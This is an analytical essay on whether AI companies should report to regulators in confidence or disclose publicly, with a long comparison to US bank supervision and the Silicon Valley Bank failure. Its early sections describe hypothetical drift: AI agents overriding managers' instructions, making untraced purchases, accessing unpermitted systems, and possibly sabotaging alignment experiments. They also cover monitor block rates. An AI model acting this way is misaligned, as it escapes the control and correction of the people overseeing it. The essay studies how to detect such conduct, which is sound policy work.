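# Confidential reporting to regulators versus public disclosure of sensitive AI information

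## Two audiences and what they would have to notice

Companies that develop advanced AI systems know things about them that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how the systems behaved in tests, how much of the company's own work they now do, and what has gone wrong. Governments have two basic ways to get companies to share this information. Under confidential reporting, a company gives a regulator information that the regulator is forbidden to publish or can choose not to publish. Under public disclosure, the company or the regulator must publish the information. A law can also combine the two, so that officials receive the full document and everyone else receives a redacted version, with some passages removed.

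Companies often defend redaction by citing trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished training method could qualify, though courts apply their own tests. Because publication permanently ends a trade secret and a confidential report to an official does not, companies have a reason to prefer the report.

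The choice of audience matters a good deal for trouble that builds slowly, such as drift in an AI-run organization, where AI systems do much of the work and make many of the decisions. Such an organization drifts when its conduct gradually moves away from what the humans in charge direct.

Drift does not require a malicious system. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agents (AI systems that place orders on their own) to keep projects on schedule and to ask a manager before any large order. Small orders go through faster. Over a year the orders get smaller and more numerous, until managers approve almost nothing the company buys, though nobody told the agents to bring this about. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the more serious possibility that AI systems doing AI research and development (R&D) could sabotage alignment experiments, which test whether a model does what its developers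 want, or poison the training of later models.

### What drift would leave in the records

Outsiders would rarely observe drift itself. At best they get records of what the organization did, and a few kinds of record seem likely to contain some sign of drift.

The most obvious sign of drift is a rising share of decisions that no human reviewed. A company that logs approvals can count these decisions, but management may have wanted the rise. For example, the head of engineering may have told agents to merge small code changes without sign-off. To tell whether the rise is drift, a reader also needs a record of what the humans decided, such as internal instructions, which companies are reluctant to publish.

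Overridden instructions are harder to explain away. For example, a manager tells an agent to stop a job and the job continues, or a manager changes a setting and an agent changes it back. Unexplained purchases are orders for computing power, data or outside services that nobody can trace to a human request, though some will turn out to be bookkeeping errors. Repeated unauthorized actions, such as agents entering systems they had no permission to use, are more significant than a single one, which may be a software fault. If the same kind of action recurs after the company has fixed the fault, that suggests the fix missed the cause.

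### A voluntary public measure

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures that bear on some of these signs, though no law required it to. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI R&D AI itself performs, how well humans oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic calls its prototype measure of AI's share of AI R&D the R&D Automation Index.

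The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, it can perform large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and at AL5 it works with no human involved. Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and put 26% of its AI R&D at the "leads" level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

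Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This is a practical way to sort a very large body of records, but it makes the index poorly suited to detecting drift in particular, because a fault in the models could affect both the work and its rating. Changing the rating model between editions could also move the figure when nothing in the company had changed.

Even a perfect index would measure automation, which can rise under full human direction. The oversight figures are more relevant. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where an automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the month's more than one billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. A separate system, which reviews activity afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts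 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a human.

These numbers give readers a useful baseline but leave out the content of the 50 cases. If the block rate fell next year, a reader with only the rate could not tell whether the agents had become better behaved or the monitor had become less effective.

### Event reports and periodic reports

Companies can file event reports when something crosses a threshold, or periodic reports on fixed dates whether or not anything has happened. California's frontier AI law, for instance, requires an event report after any of four kinds of critical safety incident. Anthropic's index would be a periodic report if the company keeps publishing it regularly, as it plans to.

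Event reports suit accidents but can miss drift, because each step can stay under the reporting threshold. In another invented case, a company must report any purchase above $1 million that no human approved. Its agents make five unapproved purchases of $50,000 each in January and sixty in December. Monthly unapproved spending rises from $250,000 to $3 million, but none of these purchases has to be reported. If the rise were steady, a quarterly table of unapproved spending would show it by summer.

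Periodic reports fail in other ways. They arrive late, and an average can hide an important incident. They are also much less useful when a company says only whether a trend is above or below a threshold, as happened with Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which had a public version and a fuller private one. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, read both. Brinsa (2026) compared the two wordings in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was also just below 2, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators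 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. This example concerns faster research rather than drift, but a published measure of drift would have the same weakness if the company reported only whether it was above or below a threshold and withheld the number.

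### Receiving, recognizing and acting

For detection to help, an audience has to receive the sign, recognize it as a sign of drift, and then act on it or force the company to act. Its chance of completing all three steps is the product of its chances at each step, given success at the earlier ones.

The following numbers are invented to show how the steps combine. A regulator receives 90% of the signs, because the company must hand over nearly everything. Its small staff recognizes 20% of those and acts on half of what it recognizes. The regulator therefore acts on 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9%, of all the signs.

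The public receives only 30% of the signs after redaction. One hundred people read what remains, and each has a 1% chance of recognizing a given sign. If they read independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one recognizes it is about 63%. Suppose 40% of recognized signs force a response, through press coverage, a lawsuit or a legislative hearing. The chance that any given sign reaches the public, is recognized and forces a response is then 0.3 × 0.63 × 0.4, or about 7.6%.

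| Invented case | Receives | Recognizes | Acts or forces action | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 90% | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| Public | 30% | 63% | 40% | 7.6% |
| Regulator with twice the skill | 90% | 40% | 50% | 18% |
| Public after heavier redaction | 10% | 63% | 40% | 2.5% |

The two audiences start with similar results, but modest changes separate them. Doubling the regulator's skill at recognizing signs raises its result from 9% to 18%. The public's result falls to about 2.5% if heavier redaction leaves 10% of the signs, and rises to about 10%, just above the regulator's original 9%, if lighter redaction leaves 40%. Extra readers can also raise the public's result, but not above 12% when 30% of signs are published and 40% of recognized signs force a response.

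The 63% is also too high, because real readers are not independent. They follow the same experts, read the same news coverage and tend to look where others are already looking, so when one misses a sign, the rest probably miss it too. If a hundred readers are equivalent to only ten independent ones, the chance of recognition drops to under 10% and the public's overall figure to about 1.1%. Redaction can also make recognition less likely, since a company may remove the most informative passages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

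The table leaves out false alarms. Suppose the company publishes 1,000 harmless entries and each of the hundred readers wrongly flags a harmless entry one time in a thousand. If we still assume independence, at least one reader will raise an alarm over about 95 of them. After a few dozen false alarms, editors and legislators stop responding, and the 40% in the last step falls. A regulator can double its recognition rate by flagging many more things, but its investigators then spend their time on false alarms too. Even full access does not remove the ambiguity. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

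A company can report to both audiences. If their successes were independent, the chance that at least one audience gets through all three steps would be about 16%, based on the first two rows of the table. The true gain from reporting to both would probably be smaller, because both audiences would miss a sign that never enters the company's records.

### Arguments for publication

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives arguments for reporting to regulators and for disclosing to the public. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the study in September 2024, and it came out in June 2025, before the state enacted its frontier AI law. The report takes no position on any particular bill. It argues that policy should "often" favor transparency to the public, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify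 harms from technology and because government resources are limited.

Bommasani and colleagues argue in general terms that many kinds of reader will notice things that a few officials miss. They don't tally who found which harm first, so how strongly the argument applies to drift depends on particular cases. It is most convincing where the harm reaches outsiders who can complain about it, but drift inside a company may not reach any outsiders for a long time.

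They also argue that when companies publish their safety practices and someone verifies them, a company that departs from good practice attracts scrutiny, and companies behave better because they expect this. If that is right, publication can do some good even if no reader ever notices a warning sign.

Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco and fossil fuels as their historical cases. Tobacco companies' internal research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described climate projections as speculative. These histories are good evidence against leaving information with the company, but weaker evidence for publishing it rather than giving it to a regulator, since much of what the companies knew had not reached officials either.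 Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is not enough without independent verification, because the tobacco companies distorted public understanding even after strong evidence was available.

The case for requiring some kind of disclosure is even stronger for the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the available evidence as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A company that reports voluntarily can stop, and it might be most tempted to stop when the numbers are bad.

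### Arguments for confidential reporting

Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure to a limited set of recipients, such as a government agency or a credible outside auditor, is sometimes better. In their view of trade secrets, companies can publish information that competitors already have with little or no harm. Companies can also give the government commercially sensitive information that is hard to publish, at little risk, provided that the government can keep it secure. They would also have companies handle details of specific security flaws with care, and warn those who can repair a flaw before disclosing it more widely. They do not accept security as a general excuse for secrecy, since companies can usually disclose broad facts about risk safely.

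Bommasani and colleagues suggest similar treatment for incident reports. An agency could keep them confidential to protect proprietary information and share anonymized findings with other developers who might have the same problem. Confidentiality may also encourage reporting, which matters because companies and practitioners often fail to file even mandatory reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite, for example, low compliance with the rules for reporting adverse reactions to vaccines.

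The First Amendment also limits the US government's power to compel speech. Bommasani and colleagues note that a disclosure rule is more likely to survive in court if it covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and is not unduly burdensome. A requirement to publish a count of unreviewed decisions might pass that test, but a requirement that a company publish its own opinion on whether it is drifting seems more open to challenge.

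All of this assumes that the agency reads the reports it receives. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reporting program will cost billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review, though they think the benefits likely far exceed the cost. They also warn that overly broad criteria elsewhere have buried useful reports among unimportant ones, and they recommend starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms. That is sensible for accidents but fits drift poorly, because nobody yet knows which small irregularities to include. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that agencies review the criteria often and revise them as reports come in, which would help if the early reports contained any trace of the problem.

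In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a different reason for withholding some facts from the public when he defended the redactions in METR's assessment. He wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would also risk giving other developers a road map for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. The argument deserves some weight, though a company with something to hide would also make it. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He did not show why a regulator should not see the full text, and his reasons concern competitors and do not obviously apply to regulators.

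METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, with about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, and sent the company a full report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR is not a regulator and had no power to order anything. According to ETV Bharat, METR's staff wrote that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than the staff consider ideal.

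Some signs still reached the public despite the redactions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the redacted assessment with Anthropic's published safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic had just told investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra concluded that the company appeared to have crossed it already. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so she relied on public documents and used METR's published judgment in place of the evidence that Anthropic had removed.

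## Bank supervision: why examination findings are secret

Confidential reporting has a long history in US banking. Examiners can read almost anything inside a bank, and the bank is not allowed to publish their conclusions. Banks also have to publish detailed accounts every quarter. This has allowed researchers to compare what supervisors knew with what investors could work out for themselves, which nobody can do yet for AI companies.

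Three federal agencies conduct most bank examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises other state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks.

### How an examination works

Federal law lets examiners question a bank's staff and inspect all of its affairs, including loan files, internal risk models and board minutes. Most banks get a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, while the largest have examiners working on them all year. Examiners typically pick a sample of loans, judge for themselves whether the borrowers will repay, and compare their judgments with the bank's own. If the bank has been too optimistic, they press it to recognize the losses.

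Examiners then rate the bank under a system called CAMELS, which dates from 1979. The name comes from its six components:

- capital adequacy, or whether the owners' funds can absorb losses
- asset quality, or how sound the loans and investments are
- management
- earnings
- liquidity, or whether the bank can pay out cash when people ask for it
- sensitivity to market risk, or how much the bank would lose if interest rates or prices moved

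The agencies agree on common standards through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, whose *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (FFIEC, 2026) sets out the scale. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the bank an overall "composite" rating on the same scale. The composite is a judgment rather than an average. Under current instructions, examiners give "special consideration" to management, so a bank with a 2 on five components and a 3 for management might get a 3 overall. When the agencies analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025, they found signs that management had influenced the composite more than any other component, particularly in recent years.

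Examiners use matters requiring attention (MRAs) to tell a bank's board and managers to correct specific faulty practices. These are not formal orders, but a bank that ignores an MRA can expect a worse rating or a formal order later. The board receives the ratings and the main findings in a report of examination.

For more serious problems, an agency can issue a cease-and-desist order or impose a fine. Federal law generally requires the agencies to publish their final orders, though they can delay publication if it would seriously threaten the bank. The bank often agrees to the terms in a consent order. The OCC (2026) explains in *OCC Rules Regarding the Availability of OCC Information* that the bank may not release even a consent order until both sides have signed it. As a result, the public learns about the most serious problems, though often late, and may never learn about those a bank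 fixes privately.

### Who owns the findings

The agencies call the ratings, reports, MRAs and related correspondence confidential supervisory information. Under Federal Reserve rules, this information remains the property of the Federal Reserve Board even when a bank holds it. With some listed exceptions, nobody may disclose it without written permission from the Board's general counsel. The OCC (2024) has a similar rule for its own information. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), which proposes loosening that agency's rules, describes the current rules as stricter still, because a bank needs prior approval for almost any disclosure outside its own staff.

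These rules stop a bank from publishing its own CAMELS rating, whether good or bad. The OCC (2019) reminded banks of this in a bulletin that also mentioned possible criminal penalties. Letting banks publish good ratings would expose the weak banks too. If 70 of 100 banks had a rating of 1 or 2 and all 70 published it, depositors could infer that the other 30 had a 3 or worse.

A bank can show the findings to its directors and employees. The OCC and the Federal Reserve also let it show them to outside lawyers and auditors, and the Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) removed the need for prior approval to share them with consultants and contractors. The agencies also share findings with one another. Depositors and ordinary investors do not receive them. A bank with publicly traded shares must still tell investors about material losses and risks, but without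 revealing what examiners said about them.

The facts underlying an examination are not necessarily secret. The OCC's 2026 proposal gives the example of a business plan that a bank writes for its own purposes and later hands to examiners. The examiners' copy would be confidential supervisory information, but the copy on the bank's computers would not. Under the same distinction, sending approval logs to a regulator would neither prevent an AI company from publishing them nor require it to.

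### What banks must publish

Every insured bank files a quarterly Call Report, formally a report of condition and income. It includes the bank's balance sheet, income, capital and overdue loans by type. The agencies publish nearly all of each bank's report online soon after the quarter ends. Because every bank fills in standard schedules, anyone can compare thousands of banks or follow one for decades.

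Like the quarterly table of unapproved purchases imagined earlier, Call Reports can show a slow trend, but they have two main weaknesses as a source of warnings. The bank prepares the numbers itself and has discretion over important ones, such as how much it expects to lose on its loans. The reports also contain very little information about whether managers understand the bank's risks or listen when someone objects.

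Examiners help with the first weakness because they check the bank's figures and can make it correct them. Outsiders therefore benefit somewhat from examinations whose results they never see. This seems to be one of the system's more useful features, and people could easily overlook it if they treat confidential reporting and public disclosure as alternatives.

### The case for secrecy

The OCC defends secrecy even while proposing to relax it. It argues that supervision depends on banks and examiners speaking candidly. If a bank expected these discussions to become public, it would be less open, and examiners would find it harder to criticize the bank frankly. Publication could also drive away customers and investors and might cause a run.

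Banks are especially vulnerable to runs because they lend money for years while promising to repay many depositors on demand. If too many depositors ask for their money at once, the bank has to sell assets quickly at a loss, and it may fail even if its loans were sound. Publishing a rating of 4 could therefore help cause the failure that the examiners were trying to prevent.

This argument applies much less to AI companies. Bad news about an AI company might drive away customers or investors, which would be unfair if the news were wrong. But losing customers does not make its AI systems harder to control, unless the company responds by cutting the staff who oversee them.

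The argument about candor applies more directly. Edward Prescott, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, developed it in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). A supervisor relies partly on what a bank chooses to reveal, and the bank weighs the consequences of being honest against those of hiding something. If the supervisor passes the information on to investors, the bank has more to lose by being honest, and the supervisor may end up knowing less than before.

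Publishing examination findings can give a bank a reason to hide its problems, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bank has a problem that would cost it $2 million in extra supervision if it told the examiners. If it hides the problem, it has a 20% chance of being caught, which would cost it $15 million. Hiding has an expected cost of $3 million, so telling the examiners is cheaper. But if the supervisor publishes whatever it learns, and investors respond by charging the bank $4 million more for funds, telling the examiners costs $6 million. Being caught now costs $19 million, so hiding has an expected cost of $3.8 million and becomes the cheaper choice. To reverse this, the supervisor would have to raise the chance of catching the bank to about 32%, or increase the penalty.

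This argument is strong for keeping interviews confidential, since an engineer who suspects that AI agents are working around an instruction might not say so if the remark could appear in the press. It is weaker for records that examiners can collect without the company's cooperation, such as automatic logs, though the company still decides what its systems log unless a rule specifies what to log.

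Publication could also affect what examiners write. The OCC proposes to let banks share findings with possible merger partners, but would forbid either side from mentioning those findings in any agreement. It worries that if a merger contract depended on a rating, the people who assign the rating would come under pressure. The incentive is clear enough, but the OCC gives no examples of this happening.

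Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra reviewed the theory for one kind of supervisory information in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014). A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Goldstein and Sapra describe several ways in which publishing the results could do harm:

- Banks lend to one another partly as insurance against unexpected needs for cash. If everyone learns in advance which banks will need help, the others may refuse to lend to them.
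- Banks may choose investments that look good in the test over ones that are better in the long run.
- Investors and depositors may overreact to bad results, because each of them expects the others to react.
- Traders may put less effort into their own research, which leaves supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

Goldstein and Sapra nonetheless conclude that disclosure is beneficial overall because it can promote financial stability. Two of their points seem relevant to AI companies. A company could tune its systems or record-keeping to a published measure, and outside researchers might stop looking for problems if they assumed an official test had already checked for them.

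### The case against secrecy

Secrecy protects supervisors as well as banks. If examiners miss a problem, or find it and do little about it, nobody outside can tell. The OCC concedes that its current rules hinder accountability by limiting public access to information needed to understand how the agency supervises banks.

Banks complain that examiners can privately impose requirements that the agencies never adopted as public rules. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, the OCC (2026) and the FDIC report a comment that heavy use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking to private supervision of individual banks. Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* describes similar pressure from officials. In January 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that broad secrecy rules can hinder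 useful cooperation. Senator Bill Hagerty urged the agencies to let banks share findings with third parties who have a legitimate need, under confidentiality agreements, and with members of Congress, in confidence.

These critics mostly want more people to have confidential access, which would help banks do business and might help Congress oversee the agencies. It would do much less for a depositor or journalist who wants to know whether a particular bank is in trouble.

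Secrecy may also make supervisors slower to act, since they face little outside pressure while a problem remains private. In the 1980s, US regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, and their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires increasingly severe action as a bank's capital ratio falls. Most of the relevant figures are public in banks' Call Reports, so a regulator who waits too long now has to explain the delay. But capital tends to fall late, after a bank has recognized its losses. A similar trigger for drift would need a measure that changes early, and no one has shown which measure does.

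### Whether supervisors or investors know more

*Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, by Allen Berger, Sally Davies and Mark Flannery (2000), provides the most direct comparison. It compares supervisors' ratings of large US bank holding companies with bond ratings and stock market measures, using quarterly data from 1989 to 1992, a period that included a recession and many bank failures.

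They tested who knew things earlier by checking whether a change in one group's assessment helped predict a later change in another's, beyond what the second group's own past assessments predicted. Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had some information before the other did. The assessments of supervisors and the stock market were much less closely related, perhaps because shareholders care about profits as well as failure, while supervisors and bondholders worry mainly about failure.

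Berger, Davies and Flannery compared how well supervisors, the bond market and the stock market predicted later changes in the companies' performance. Supervisors did much worse overall than either market, but they may have been more accurate than the markets when their inspections were recent. This suggests that much of a supervisor's advantage comes from having just been inside the bank, and fades as the findings age.

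Robert DeYoung and colleagues (2001) found stronger evidence that examiners learn things the market doesn't know in *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices*. They studied examinations of large national banks between 1989 and 1995 and the prices of subordinated bonds issued by the banks' parent companies. Holders of these bonds are paid after other creditors in a failure, so they have a strong reason to watch for trouble. The part of each exam rating that public data could not predict helped explain later bond prices. This showed that the examinations had produced significant new information, which bond prices took several more months to reflect fully.

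The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different things. DeYoung and colleagues tested whether a fresh examination produced information that bond prices did not already reflect. Berger, Davies and Flannery compared the overall accuracy of supervisors' and investors' assessments, including long periods when the supervisors' ratings were old. Supervisors can have valuable information that investors lack and still be worse forecasters on average.

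More recent work also supports the value of examinations. The FFIEC cites research by Correia and colleagues (2025) suggesting that supervisory ratings predict bank failure better than balance-sheet figures alone. It also cites evidence from Kupiec and colleagues (2017) that banks lend much less after a downgrade, even after accounting for some other differences between banks. A secret rating can apparently change what a bank does, though downgraded banks may also have had weaknesses that the researchers could not measure.

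These studies compared forecasts of financial trouble, which investors have every reason to look for, and none measured anything like drift. Drift could be profitable for some time. The purchasing agents described earlier sped up their company's projects, and an investor who noticed might have been pleased. So the good record of bond and stock markets is a weak reason to expect investors to catch drift. The finding about recent inspections probably applies better to AI companies, because an annual inspection of a company changing as quickly as Anthropic's automation index suggests would soon be out of date.

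### The 2009 stress tests

In the spring of 2009, during the financial crisis, US supervisors published findings about named banks of a kind they usually keep confidential. They had tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against a deeper recession and estimated that the group could lose about $600 billion over two years. On May 7 they announced that ten of the companies needed to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America.

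In *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino used an event study to examine investors' reactions. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from movements in the overall market. The difference, called the abnormal return, roughly measures how much the announcement surprised investors.

Investors had largely worked out in advance which companies would have to raise capital, but not how much. Anthropic left the same kind of detail out of its public Risk Report. Companies with bigger shortfalls than investors seemed to expect had lower abnormal returns when the results came out. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino concluded that the tests helped calm the panic by producing information the market needed.

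This success warrants caution. The study covered only 19 companies in one crisis, and the three researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the tests. The government had also promised to provide capital to any tested company that could not raise it privately, so depositors who read about a shortfall knew that someone would fill it. Without that promise, publishing the same results might have had a very different effect.

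The Federal Reserve runs regular stress tests and publishes the results for individual banks. In late 2025 it proposed publishing the details of its models as well. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reported Bowman's criticism that the program had "limited transparency" and no meaningful way to appeal. It also reported the worry that banks could use the models to game the results and lower their capital requirements. An AI regulator that used a fixed set of tests would face a similar choice, because it could publish the results without publishing the tests.

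### What the agencies are changing

The FDIC proposed looser secrecy rules in June 2026, and the OCC followed in August. Both proposals would let banks share examination findings with more people without first asking the regulator, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Comments on the OCC's proposal were due by October 5, and the ABA Banking Journal reported that the FDIC would extend its deadline to match.

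| Possible recipient | OCC proposal | FDIC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated companies | Yes | Yes |
| Service providers | Yes, if incorporated in the US | Yes, if they meet the FDIC's definition |
| Candidates for senior executive jobs | One at a time for each job, with board approval | After a job offer |
| Possible merger partners | Up to three, during good-faith talks | Up to three in five years, if they are insured institutions |
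| Majority shareholders | Under consideration | Yes |
| Groups that combine data from many banks | Yes, if nonprofit | Under consideration |
| Anyone, for findings at least 25 years old | OCC would normally release them on request | Banks could normally release them |
| The public, for a named bank's current rating | No | No |

The OCC argues that releasing the findings after 25 years would do little harm to candor, because most of the people involved have moved on and the criticisms no longer apply. Findings that old would help historians judge the supervisors but would come far too late to help anyone notice drift.

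The provision on combined data is more promising. A university could collect findings from many banks under a confidentiality agreement, remove the names, and publish research on emerging risks. The FDIC asks how it should prevent readers from working out which bank the data came from. This is manageable with thousands of banks but would be much harder with AI, because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models and a knowledgeable reader could probably guess which one had the incident.

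In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC also finalized a rule that limits when examiners can issue MRAs. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) gives its effective date as November 2. Under the October 2025 proposal, examiners could issue an MRA only for an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice. The practice must have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be one that could reasonably be expected to harm them or cause a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners could still make suggestions about other weaknesses, but could not treat those suggestions like MRAs. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, although Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that it has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

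Supporters of the rule told the agencies that examiners had spent too much of banks' time on matters with little bearing on financial safety. Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The OCC and the FDIC rejected this argument, partly because the opponents had not demonstrated the link. That reason seems a little unfair, since the findings that might demonstrate the link are confidential. The rule has made supervision more open in one respect, since the OCC published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

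The FFIEC's May 2026 proposal to revise CAMELS takes the same approach. It would end the special consideration for management and generally reserve management ratings of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create material financial risk, with exceptions for problems such as unreliable reporting and significant lawbreaking. It would also remove a bank's responsiveness to auditors and supervisors from the listed factors for that rating. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside a similar change the Federal Reserve made to its ratings for large institutions in November 2025.

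Bowman, who also chairs the FFIEC, called the new framework "a decisive shift toward transparency" in a statement published by the NCUA, the credit union regulator. She meant that the criteria would be clearer to banks, but their individual ratings would stay secret.

For ordinary banking, the agencies may be right that examiners should focus on money. Drift is a harder case, because its first signs would probably be weak controls and ignored instructions, well before any financial loss. An AI regulator that copied the new standards could have full access to a company and still have little basis for a formal finding until the damage was measurable. The FFIEC acknowledges a similar risk at banks, where managers may neglect controls that no longer affect their ratings and delays in fixing problems could lead to losses, but it expects these effects to be modest.

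## Silicon Valley Bank: what examiners and investors each knew

Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on March 10, 2023, after its depositors tried to withdraw most of their money in two days. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank jointly with the state of California, then published many examination records that regulators normally keep confidential. Anyone can now compare what examiners wrote about the bank with what was public at the time.

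Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mostly served technology and life sciences companies and the venture capital firms that invested in them. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes how SVB's assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, as clients deposited money raised from investors. The bank put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost market value, and clients began to withdraw deposits because they were raising less new money.

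### Two timelines

The confidential column below comes mainly from the OIG and from the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. Much of the public column comes from another chapter of that review, *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Short sellers are investors who profit if a share price falls.

| Date | What supervisors recorded in confidence | What the public could see |
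|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Overall rating of 2 (satisfactory), liquidity rating of 1 (strong) | Very fast growth |
| November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity; officials postpone a possible downgrade | Share price peaks |
| April to June 2022 | Three urgent findings on governance; internal warning about losses on bonds | Short sellers increase their bets |
| August 2022 | Overall and management ratings fall to 3, liquidity to 2 | Quarterly filings show growing losses on bonds |
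| October to November 2022 | Finding that the bank's interest-rate model is unreliable | Share price falls almost 30% after an earnings call |
| February 2023 | Briefing puts losses on bonds at 110% of capital | *Financial Times* article; annual report |
| March 8 to 10, 2023 | 31 findings still open; enforcement document still in draft | Bank announces a loss; depositors run |

### What examiners found and how they escalated it

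SVB passed $100 billion in assets in late 2020, and a larger and more experienced Federal Reserve team took over its supervision during 2021. That team's first major examination covered liquidity. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* lists six findings from it, including unrealistic stress tests, poor analysis of which deposits might leave, and emergency funding plans that the bank had barely tested. In one finding, examiners noted that recent deposits were concentrated in uninsured accounts. All six findings were still open when the bank failed.

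In late 2021, the new team also considered lowering the bank's governance rating. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials decided they needed more evidence to reverse that judgment. They postponed the ratings by six months. The ratings issued in August 2022 included the bank's first downgrade since at least 2017.

By then SVB was failing its own liquidity test. From July 2022 it had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, but at the end of August it was about $18 billion short. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of this as an "operational" shortfall. The Federal Reserve later concluded that SVB had apparently broken the rule and that an order to fix the problem immediately would have been appropriate. In October the bank changed two sets of assumptions in the test, which reduced the liquid assets it needed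 to pass by roughly $8 billion and $5 billion without making it any safer.

The bank handled interest-rate risk in much the same way. It had exceeded its own long-term limits on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 it responded by assuming that deposits would stay longer. Examiners saw the breaches in three successive annual examinations but raised them only as advice. They postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to deal with governance and liquidity first. They made their only formal finding on interest rates in November 2022, after the bank's model had predicted rising income while actual income was falling.

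In May 2022, supervisors issued three urgent findings on SVB's governance, about the board, risk management and internal audit. They already knew that SVB was replacing its chief risk officer, who had left in April. The post stayed empty until December. Federal rules required the bank to have a qualified person in the job, but supervisors decided not to cite a violation because the bank was looking for one.

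In August 2022 supervisors also planned a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing these problems. According to the Federal Reserve, staff in San Francisco, two groups at the Board in Washington and California's regulator all helped draft it, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, more than seven months after work on it began.

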